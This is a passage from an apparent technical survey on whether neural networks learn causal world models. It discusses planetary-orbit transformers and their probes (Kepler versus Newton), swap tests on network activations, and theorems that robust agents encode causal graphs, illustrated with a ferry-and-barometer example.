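Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 should therefore raise the child's probability from 0.5 to 0.68. The child's probability should never exceed 0.8, however high the parent's probability is.

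The two predictions moved together roughly as this formula requires, with the smallest errors in the 90% context. The same push also had a larger effect on the parent after two children, by about the factor that the normalisation step predicts. Checking both predictions is a stronger test than checking either one alone, because a direction that only pushed the output towards the parent's + symbol would not be expected to change the prediction for the child by the right amount. Mohammadpour and Franke conclude that the mechanism is genuine Bayesian inference for this task.

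The example also shows why the two kinds of causality need separate names. In the program that generated the data, the parent causes the children, but inside the network, the children's symbols cause the belief coordinate, which causes the prediction of the parent. The causal order is reversed inside the network because the network has to infer a cause from its effects.

### A common cause or a chain

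The experiments don't establish whether the middle variable is a common cause. Another program could instead use a chain, in which the first child is drawn at random, the middle variable copies the first child, and the second child copies the middle variable, each copy being made with a probability of 80%.

In both programs, all three variables are + with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the other seven combinations are also equally likely under either one. If the first child is +, the second child is + with a probability of

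0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

in both. But the programs respond differently to interventions.

| Probability of + | Common cause | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Second child, after seeing that the first is + | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Second child, after forcing the first to + | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| First child, after forcing the middle variable to + | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second child, after forcing the middle variable to + | 0.8 | 0.8 |

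In the common-cause program, forcing the first child leaves the middle variable unchanged, so the second child stays at 0.5. In the chain, the forced value passes along the links and the second child rises to 0.68.

Shuffled triplets from the two programs would have identical statistics, so networks trained on the chain would respond in the same way to a push along the belief coordinate. The push changes what the network infers from a symbol, but it doesn't force the first child to take a value in the program that generates the data. When the push raises the parent's probability to 0.8, the prediction for the second child rises to 0.68, which could be mistaken for support for the chain.

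The children are correlated but independent once we know the parent. If we assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, only a common-cause structure or a chain in either direction fits this pattern.

Mohammadpour and Franke describe the networks' success as a simple form of recovering the relevant causal variables, but acknowledge that it is impossible to recover the parent's precise causal role in their set-up. They attribute this to known limits on inferring causes from data, and say only that their design "partially" separates the two kinds of causality. We know the parent is a common cause because they wrote the program that draws it first.

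## Transformers that predict planetary orbits

A network can predict a system accurately by a method that fails as soon as someone disturbs the system. Planetary orbits are a good example because there are two well-known ways to predict them, one based on Kepler's work and one on Newton's. Both work until something pushes the planet, after which their predictions can differ.

### Two ways to continue an orbit

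Kepler discovered in the early 17th century that planets move on ellipses with the sun at one focus. If the sun is at the origin and r is the planet's distance from it, every position (x, y) on such an ellipse satisfies

r + A₁x + A₂y = p,

where A₁, A₂ and p are constants. The vector (A₁, A₂) points towards the place where the planet comes closest to the sun. Its length is the eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a very elongated ellipse. The Keplerian method works out the three constants from the planet's past positions and then moves the planet further along the same ellipse. Three positions are enough in principle, but using more makes the fit less sensitive to errors.

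The Newtonian method calculates the force. In units where the gravitational constant times the sun's mass is 1 (GM = 1), the planet's acceleration is −(x, y)/r³. If someone records its position at intervals of Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + Δt² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. The method needs only the two latest positions.

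On a circular orbit of radius 1, the planet moves at a speed of 1. With Δt = 0.2, a planet that was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0) will next be at (0.980, 0.199) by either method.

### Pushing the planet

Now suppose someone pushes the planet forwards at (1, 0) and raises its speed by 20%, to 1.2. Its energy per unit of mass becomes

v²/2 − 1/r = 0.72 − 1 = −0.28.

The energy determines the semi-major axis, which is half the ellipse's longest diameter:

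a = −1/(2 × energy) = 1/0.56 ≈ 1.79.

The planet is now moving too fast for a circular orbit, so it will travel outwards. This makes (1, 0) the closest point of its new orbit. The closest distance on an ellipse is a(1 − e), so e = 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

| | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at (1, 0) | 1 | 1.2 |
| Semi-major axis | 1 | 1.79 |
| Eccentricity | 0 | 0.44 |
| Farthest distance from the sun | 1 | 2.57 |
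| Time for one orbit | 6.28 | 14.99 |

Neither method can predict the push from earlier positions, but the Newtonian method needs only one position after the push to predict accurately again. One step after the push, the planet is at (0.980, 0.238). The formula then gives (0.922, 0.468) for the next step, which is correct to three decimals, while continuing the old circle gives (0.921, 0.389). The old circle's error is small at first, but it is about 3.1 units when the planet reaches its farthest point.

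After a push changes a planet's velocity, a Keplerian method that fits 99 positions from before the push and one from after it will still give an orbit close to the old circle. The planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, so the push changes the ellipse, but the method treats the ellipse as a fixed cause of the positions. The method would work again if it used only positions from after the push, because the planet still moves on an ellipse.

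### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each system had up to ten planets, and the planets did not affect each other. The transformer received the positions of the sun and the planets at intervals of a week or six months and learned to predict the next position. On new systems its R², the share of the variation that its predictions explained, was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planets stay still.

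To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples. It requires a proposed state, which here consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe works like this:

1. Make 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples that pair an orbit with an invented quantity. The quantity is a randomly weighted sum of the components of the state.
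2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Let every copy make predictions for the same new inputs.
4. Measure how similar the predictions are for each pair of inputs.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

Many functions fit a small dataset, so the probe checks whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs with similar states, rather than counting right answers. The orbit network did poorly, often making different predictions for orbits with similar states and similar predictions for orbits with very different states.

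Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, a simple function of the state. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², but five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave the true state to an oracle that looked up the two most similar training examples, the same search found the correct law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information for a method that had access to the state.

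The particular formulas probably mean little, since a search for a formula returns one even when the predictions follow no simple law. A network trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed, so the huge difference in mass between planets and stars was probably not the problem.

The probe is simpler when the state has finitely many values and the invented quantity is 0 or 1. Let m be the fine-tuned copy and φ(x) the state for input x. Two probabilities then matter:

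- P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′)), which measures whether the copies respect the state
- P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)), which measures whether they distinguish different states

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They tested networks that track a position on a line as someone moves left, moves right or stays put. With five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although its most likely move was legal 99.9% of the time. A transformer not trained on Othello games did as well on the first measure and better on the second, with 0.71 and 0.84.

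The Othello networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both, so they seem to have generalised partly from the legal moves.

### Whether fine-tuning hides what a network has learned

Edits to Othello-GPT's activations showed that a network trained on Othello games can have an internal board and use it. This is a reason for caution about fine-tuning tests, because a network could represent the state and still generalise badly when fine-tuned on 100 examples.

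Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this happened with the orbits. They repeated the experiment, but instead of fine-tuning the network, they froze its weights and trained a linear probe to predict the force from its activations. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the original training distribution.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
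|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning also made the planet's speed and distance from the sun harder to read from the network, while information about mass remained. Internò and colleagues suggest that the network could rely on shortcuts because the star's mass never varied in the fine-tuning data. That is plausible for the solar system experiment, where all the planets orbit one star. But the experiment with the larger dataset also failed to produce the right law, and Vafa and colleagues describe star masses in that dataset between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's.

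Fine-tuning can also make it seem that a network had already learned something it had not. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly, and linear probes could not recover the explosion's energy from them. Fine-tuning a whole network reduced the average error in the energy from 140% to 18%. The network had apparently learned the energy during fine-tuning.

These results make it hard to conclude from the inductive bias probe that the orbit network contained no information about force. But a linear probe can't show that the network uses the force to predict positions, and a correlation of 0.91 is well short of an exact law. A random network of the same size would be a useful comparison, because its layers also compute many non-linear functions of the positions. The two groups also measure different things. Vafa and colleagues want to know whether a network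 will be useful for new tasks, and if ordinary fine-tuning destroys its knowledge of forces, that knowledge is of limited use to someone who relies on fine-tuning.

Changes to the original training can help too. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several orbit transformers in the same way, with 25 force labels per orbit. They then measured the agreement between predicted and true force directions (1 is perfect). A standard transformer averaged 0.34. A transformer that used positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict how its own representation of each planet would change scored 0.54. Since the fine-tuning was the same, it can't be the only reason for poor results, but the comparison used only one training run per design.

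### From Kepler to Newton by shortening the context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the original network's design prevented it from learning Newtonian mechanics. They found three problems with the design, the first being how the network received positions.

Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Each bin had its own token, represented by a vector of 768 numbers that started out random. The network wasn't given the order of the bins, so it had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues used linear probes to read the coordinates from the trained vectors, R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter.

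They then studied how such a map develops in a simpler task, predicting waves in one dimension. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and doubling the data reduces it by slightly more than half. Longer vectors stopped helping after about eight dimensions.

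Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker". They argue that a network can't calculate the force without knowing the distance, but the original network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers may have made up for the poor map. Internò and colleagues could read the force fairly well from one of those layers. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the map could be stored non-linearly.

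They solved this by using the coordinates themselves as inputs and outputs. But a small error in one predicted position then became part of the input for the next, and when the network was given 50 real positions and predicted the rest, its planets often fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, the new design predicted better than the one with bins at every data size they tried. Without noise, the design with bins could predict better when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had chosen it.

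Even then, the network didn't become Newtonian with a context of 100 positions. Linear probes could read the ellipse more accurately than the force. With a context of two positions, they could read the force more accurately.

| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The change was gradual for context lengths in between. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, probably because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise. So the network that was better at predicting undisturbed planets seems more likely to be wrong about a pushed one.

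Two positions are enough only because GM was always 1 in these simulations. The original data had stars of different masses, so a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star was pulling.

The orbit with a = 1.79 and e = 0.44 is within the range of Liu and colleagues' training data, which had semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8. All the training orbits began at their closest point to the sun. The first two positions from the push onwards would therefore resemble the start of an ordinary orbit, so a network with a context of two should predict the rest well. A network with a context of 100 would receive a path with a sudden change, which no training orbit had. It might recover quickly by giving more weight to recent positions, but researchers would need to test this.

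### Swapping one ellipse for another

The evidence for both kinds of network comes from probing. Liu and colleagues trained new networks with different context lengths, but they didn't intervene on activations. Probes are especially hard to interpret here because each description can be calculated from the other. With GM = 1, the force depends only on the position, and the position and velocity determine the ellipse.

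Interventions provide evidence for a simpler system, the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on this system. The proposed explanation was that the transformer used the matrix exponential, a standard formula for calculating the system's later state. When researchers altered the corresponding representation, the output moved in the direction expected from the formula.

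A swap test could provide similar evidence for the Keplerian network. The high-level model would calculate the planet's next position from two variables, the ellipse and the planet's direction from the sun. The base input could be the circular orbit and the source an orbit with a = 1.79 and e = 0.44, where both planets are currently at (1, 0). If DAS found a subspace for the ellipse, swapping the source's value into the base run should change the predicted next position from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.980, 0.238).

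If such swaps worked for many new orbits and passed the checks for false alignments, they would show that the ellipse variable drives the network's predictions. In the high-level model, the ellipse determines the positions, and changing the planet's motion has no effect on the ellipse. If we read that model as a description of planets, it implies that a pushed planet keeps its ellipse, but the swaps would not show this.

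In this example, the swap makes the network predict the right position for the pushed planet because we used the planet's energy to choose the source orbit. The swap replaces the ellipse directly, whereas a real push changes the velocity, and the swap test doesn't connect a 20% increase in speed with an eccentricity of 0.44.

The swap test might also fail to distinguish a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one if the alignment map is flexible enough to convert position and velocity into an ellipse and a place on it. A simpler experiment is to change the older positions in the input and keep the last two. This should change a Keplerian network's prediction but not a Newtonian network's.

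Vafa and colleagues describe generating their training data by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position at any time on a fixed ellipse. Liu and colleagues generated theirs by calculating the effect of gravity step by step. Both procedures give the same path for an undisturbed planet. But raising the planet's speed halfway through the step-by-step program would put it on a new ellipse. The Kepler program has no separate velocity to change, so its planet would continue along the old one. As with the two barometer environments, we can't tell from a network trained on the positions which program produced them. The Keplerian model would correctly predict the effects of interventions in the Kepler program, but not of interventions on real planets.

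Learning more physics from undisturbed orbits may not solve this problem. Christou and colleagues trained transformers to output a planet's angular momentum as well as predict its position, which lowered the average forecasting error. Angular momentum stays constant on an undisturbed orbit, but the push in our example raises it from 1 to 1.2. A network that learned to keep angular momentum constant could therefore make the wrong prediction after a push.

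Christou and colleagues also tested an intervention that should have had no effect. They added a second planet to systems in which planets don't influence each other, so the first planet's true orbit stayed the same, but the networks' forecasts got worse. The networks had trained only on systems with one planet, where a network can forecast accurately without learning that another planet would make no difference.

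To test whether a change inside a network corresponds to a push on an object, researchers need to know what the push would do. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) could find this out by rerunning a simulator of two colliding objects with an object's velocity or position changed. They trained a recurrent network on ordinary paths and on paths with changed velocities, then looked for a small change to its hidden state that would have the same effect as a given change in velocity. They made this change once, let the network predict the next 12 steps without further input, and compared its predictions with the simulator's path after the real velocity change. Changes within a four-dimensional subspace of the 192-dimensional hidden state were enough to pass their tests for velocity, but a similar attempt to change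 an object's position failed.

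## Agents whose choices reveal the environment's causal graph

A network that only predicts undisturbed data can learn the same thing from environments with different causal structures. But an agent that is wrong about the causes will sometimes choose badly after someone changes its environment, so its choices can be evidence about the environment's causal structure.

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem is much weaker than the slogan, because a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model under it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves something closer to the slogan. If an agent makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can work out an approximate causal model of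 the environment from those decisions.

### A decision under changing conditions

In this set-up, an agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the result is. The utility depends on the decision and on the environment's variables. Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the variables include all of their common causes. The agent may see only some of the variables, or none.

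Richens and Everitt treat changes to the environment, which they call distribution shifts, as interventions. They use local interventions, which change a variable without taking any other variable into account, for example by forcing it to a value or swapping its two values. They also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random. The agent knows what the shift is but can't practise under it, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. The agent's regret is the expected utility of the best decision minus that of its own decision.

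The first of two main assumptions is that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that matter for the utility, which is true of forecasting the weather but not of driving a car. The second is that no single decision is best in all circumstances. If one were, an agent could succeed by always choosing it, without knowing anything about the environment.

If such an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, except in a set of cases with measure zero. In one such case, a variable changes how predictable the result is but not its average, so it never affects which decision is best.

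### Finding the switching point

The barometer example shows how the proof works. Suppose a ferry company uses an agent to decide whether to sail each day. Sailing earns 1 in calm weather and loses 9 in a storm, and staying in port earns 0. The agent doesn't see the barometer, but it knows about any interventions. We want to find p, the probability of a storm after someone pushes the needle to "high risk".

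Sailing then earns 1 − 10p on average. If the agent stays in port, we learn only that p is at least 0.1. To learn more, we can ask what it would do under a mixture. With probability q someone pushes the needle, and otherwise someone forces the weather to be calm. Sailing now earns

q(1 − 10p) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 10pq.

An agent with zero regret sails when q is below 1/(10p) and stays in port when q is above it. If it switches at q*, then p = 1/(10q*). We can do the same for "low risk".

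| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Switching point, needle pushed to "high risk" | 0.200 | 0.135 |
| Probability of a storm | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Switching point, needle pushed to "low risk" | 0.200 | 0.385 |
| Probability of a storm | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The agent's decisions show that the needle has no effect on storms in A and an effect of 0.48 in B, although the two environments produce the same logbook. An agent that treated pushing the needle like reading it would use B's switching points in A. With the needle pushed to "low risk" and q = 0.38, it would sail and lose 0.9 on average, so an agent with low regret can't be making this mistake.

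We can then work backwards to earlier causes, which lets us distinguish A from the version of B where the machine changes the air pressure. In both environments, the probability of a storm is 0.8 if we force the pressure to be low and 0.2 if we force it to be high, wherever the needle is. The agent therefore switches at 0.125 and 0.5 in both.

Next, we force only the reading. If r is the resulting probability of low pressure, the probability of a storm is 0.2 + 0.6r. When we set the reading to "high risk", the agent's switching point implies a storm probability of 0.5 in A, so r = 0.5. In the other environment it implies 0.74, so r = 0.9. The reading therefore affects the pressure only in the other environment.

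The general proof also starts with the direct causes of the utility and moves upstream, using the probabilities already known to find those of each variable. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* describes this as an argument by induction.

In A, the reading doesn't influence storms, so it matters to the company only if the agent sees it. The proof covers this case too. We can mix "force the pressure to be low" with "force the needle to 'high risk' and the weather to be calm". An agent that sees "high risk" must then judge which intervention happened, and its switching point depends on how often low pressure produces that reading. The switching point is 0.137 if low pressure produces it 90% of the time, and 0.222 if it does so half the time.

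### Agents that make mistakes

An agent whose regret can be as high as δ may switch anywhere between (1 − δ)/(10p) and (1 + δ)/(10p). For example, if δ is 0.1 and the agent switches at 0.2, then p is between 0.45 and 0.55. This margin of error could hide a small effect of the needle, but not an effect of 0.48.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph may leave out weak arrows but contains no false ones. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for an agent to choose with low regret.

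They tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated agents that chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret limit. Even when that limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results show that the procedure tolerates mistakes by the agents, but not whether training a network produces agents this robust, because the simulation calculated the best decisions directly.

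The theorem also doesn't show where the agent gets its causal knowledge. An agent trained only on the logbook isn't guaranteed low regret in both A and B. Richens and Everitt say that the problem of adapting to new conditions contains a hidden causal discovery problem.

The switching points are evidence about the environment only if we know that the regret is low, and learning that requires testing the agent in the environment. Without such a test, switching points of 0.135 and 0.385 show only that the agent acts as if the needle controls storms. But anyone who can push the needle and watch the weather could measure the effect directly. The procedure is more useful when the variables are hard to observe. Richens and Everitt imagine two diseases that doctors can cure but not detect. Researchers could infer how the diseases affect each other from how the doctors' use of pain medication changes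 after each cure.

### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a machine and then starting it, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

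For example, suppose a robot can press a button that starts a machine with a probability of 0.7. A researcher who can only set goals and watch the robot's first action can estimate this number. The researcher gives the robot a choice:

- Raise the left arm, then start the machine at most k times in 10 tries.
- Raise the right arm, then start it more than k times in 10 tries.

The chance of at most six successes is 35%, so the best choice for k = 6 is the right arm. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so the best choice for k = 7 is the left arm. The algorithm raises k until the robot switches to the left arm, subtracts a half from that k and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 0.65. A robot with a failure rate of 50% could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.55 and 0.75.

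More tries give a better estimate. For an agent with a failure rate of at most δ on goals up to depth n, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten tries require a depth of 21, because each try takes two subgoals and raising an arm takes one more. For P = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the limit is 0.14 at this depth and 0.05 at a depth of 201. With a failure rate of 90%, the limit at a depth of 201 is again 0.14. So an agent that can pursue long goals must have learned a lot about its environment, even if it succeeds much less often than the best possible agent. It can still miss rare events. For P = 0.01, the limit at a depth of 201 is also about 0.01, so the agent may behave as if the event never happens.

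Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. They need to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If every button has the same chance of starting the machine, all choices are equally good, so we can't infer that chance from the agent's choice. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't use even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices to bound the transition probabilities. The ferry agent also makes only one decision, but we can learn about its environment by varying the odds by known amounts, and we can use long goals for the same purpose with the robot.

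Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

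Longer goals helped little when the agent had little experience, presumably because the remaining error was in what the agent had learned. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the algorithm still worked well on average. The agents planned with an explicit model of the environment, which the algorithm had no access to. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a model from an agent's choices, but it does not show how well the algorithm works on agents without an explicit model.

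### Transition probabilities and causal arrows

The model recovered from the robot is less informative than a causal graph. It gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, but if a state consists of several variables, it doesn't show how those variables affect each other at a given moment.

Suppose the ferry agent's state consists of the day's pressure and barometer reading, and its only actions are sailing and staying in port. The transition probabilities are the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle controls the pressure. The same plans are therefore best in both environments, so success at any number of goals can't show which one the agent is in. If the agent could also push the needle, the transition probabilities would include the effect of the push.

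Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that transition probabilities don't determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

### How much the theorems assume

The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including variables the agent never sees. Nobody could check this for an agent in a hospital or a city. Richens and Everitt acknowledge the problem and expect that agents robust to fewer interventions would reveal a less complete graph, but they don't work out which arrows a given set of interventions would reveal. The researcher also has to supply the utility function and the list of variables, and the procedure finds arrows only between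 variables on that list.

It also matters that the agent knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result stronger, because an agent needs to know everything required to handle a known shift in order to handle an unknown one. But unknown shifts bring a further difficulty, which Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) illustrate in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* with a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. An agent that sees only the new frequency can't tell whether half of all tails now become heads, or all tails become heads and half of all heads become tails. If the coin had originally landed heads 90% of the time, the first change would raise this to 95% and the second would lower it to 55%.

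In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version of the theorem without the assumption that decisions don't affect the environment. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose decisions affect the traffic it drives through. Ceriscioli and Mohan also applied their version to sequences of decisions with incomplete information, and identified conditions under which one robust agent reveals enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. Dropping the assumption makes the theorem relevant to many more agents, but they still have to be robust to a wide range of shifts.

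*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes the assumptions about goal-directed agents. It allows agents that choose at random and can't see the whole state, and it requires success on far fewer goals. For random agents, the failure rate must be below 50%. Without this limit, the robot in the example could qualify by tossing a coin to decide which arm to raise and then doing its best. It would achieve the goal half the time, which is at least half the best possible success rate, so its failure rate would be at most 50%, but its choice of arm would reveal nothing.

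*What Capable Agents Must Know* limits the average failure instead of the worst one, which is more realistic because all the agents in the 2025 experiment failed completely at some goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier theorems give the agent an explicit description of its task or environment. If the agent has only its own experience to rely on, any information about its environment must be in its memory. Researchers can look for the information there, though they would still have to show how the agent uses it.

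### The same decisions from different networks

An agent's decisions can reveal a causal graph even if the agent doesn't compute with that graph. One ferry agent might estimate the pressure, work out the probability of a storm and then calculate the expected earnings. Another might store the average earnings from sailing under each intervention and combine these numbers for mixtures of interventions. Both would make the same decisions, so we would infer the same graph from the points where their decisions switch, even though the second agent has no variable for pressure.

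Richens and Everitt call a robust agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, and that description fits both agents. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their theorem doesn't show what an agent uses its model for.

They see advantages in working from behaviour. It doesn't require access to activations, and the same algorithm works for any architecture. But they concede that their method can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly.

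They also warn that using edits to a network's internal state as evidence of a world model "risks circular reasoning". They argue that requiring the agent to respond consistently to such edits assumes that it behaves well under interventions, and therefore that it has a causal model. This objection would be fair if the researcher assumed the responses, but in an interchange intervention test the researcher measures them, and they can contradict the high-level model.

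### Testing both claims on the same cases

To show that a network has the right causal model of its environment and computes with it, researchers need to intervene on both the environment and the network. Suppose a trained network operates the ferry in a simulation of environment A. In one test, researchers push the needle to "low risk" with probability 0.3 and otherwise force the weather to be calm. Sailing loses 0.5 on average in A but would earn 0.22 in B. If the network stays in port, and has low regret in many other cases where the best decision depends on which graph is correct, its behaviour is evidence for A's graph.

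The researchers would then run a swap test on these cases. Their high-level model might have a variable for the probability of low pressure, which determines the probability of a storm and therefore the decision. To tell this variable apart from stored earnings, they could include cases where the simulator reverses the weather, so that storms come on days that would have been calm. Each intervention in the table has a probability of 0.3, and otherwise the weather is calm.

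| Run | Probability of low pressure | Probability of a storm after the intervention | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: needle pushed to "low risk", weather reversed | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stay |
| Source: pressure forced low | 1 | 0.8 | Stay |
| Base with the source's pressure variable | 1 | 0.2 | Sail |

The swap should make the network sail, even though it stays in port on both original inputs. If the researchers had instead copied a stored value for the source's earnings, the network would still stay in port. Swaps like this could therefore distinguish the two kinds of network, which we can't do from behaviour alone.

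To show that the pressure variable produces the network's success, researchers would also have to rule out a false pass like the one in Llama's addition. For example, they could remove the variable and check that regret rises under the same shifts. The shifts need to be the same because a network might estimate the pressure on ordinary days but rely on something else when someone interferes with the barometer. Liu and Chen's experiment with colliding objects comes close to this design because it compared edits to a network with reruns of the simulator, but the network made predictions rather than decisions.
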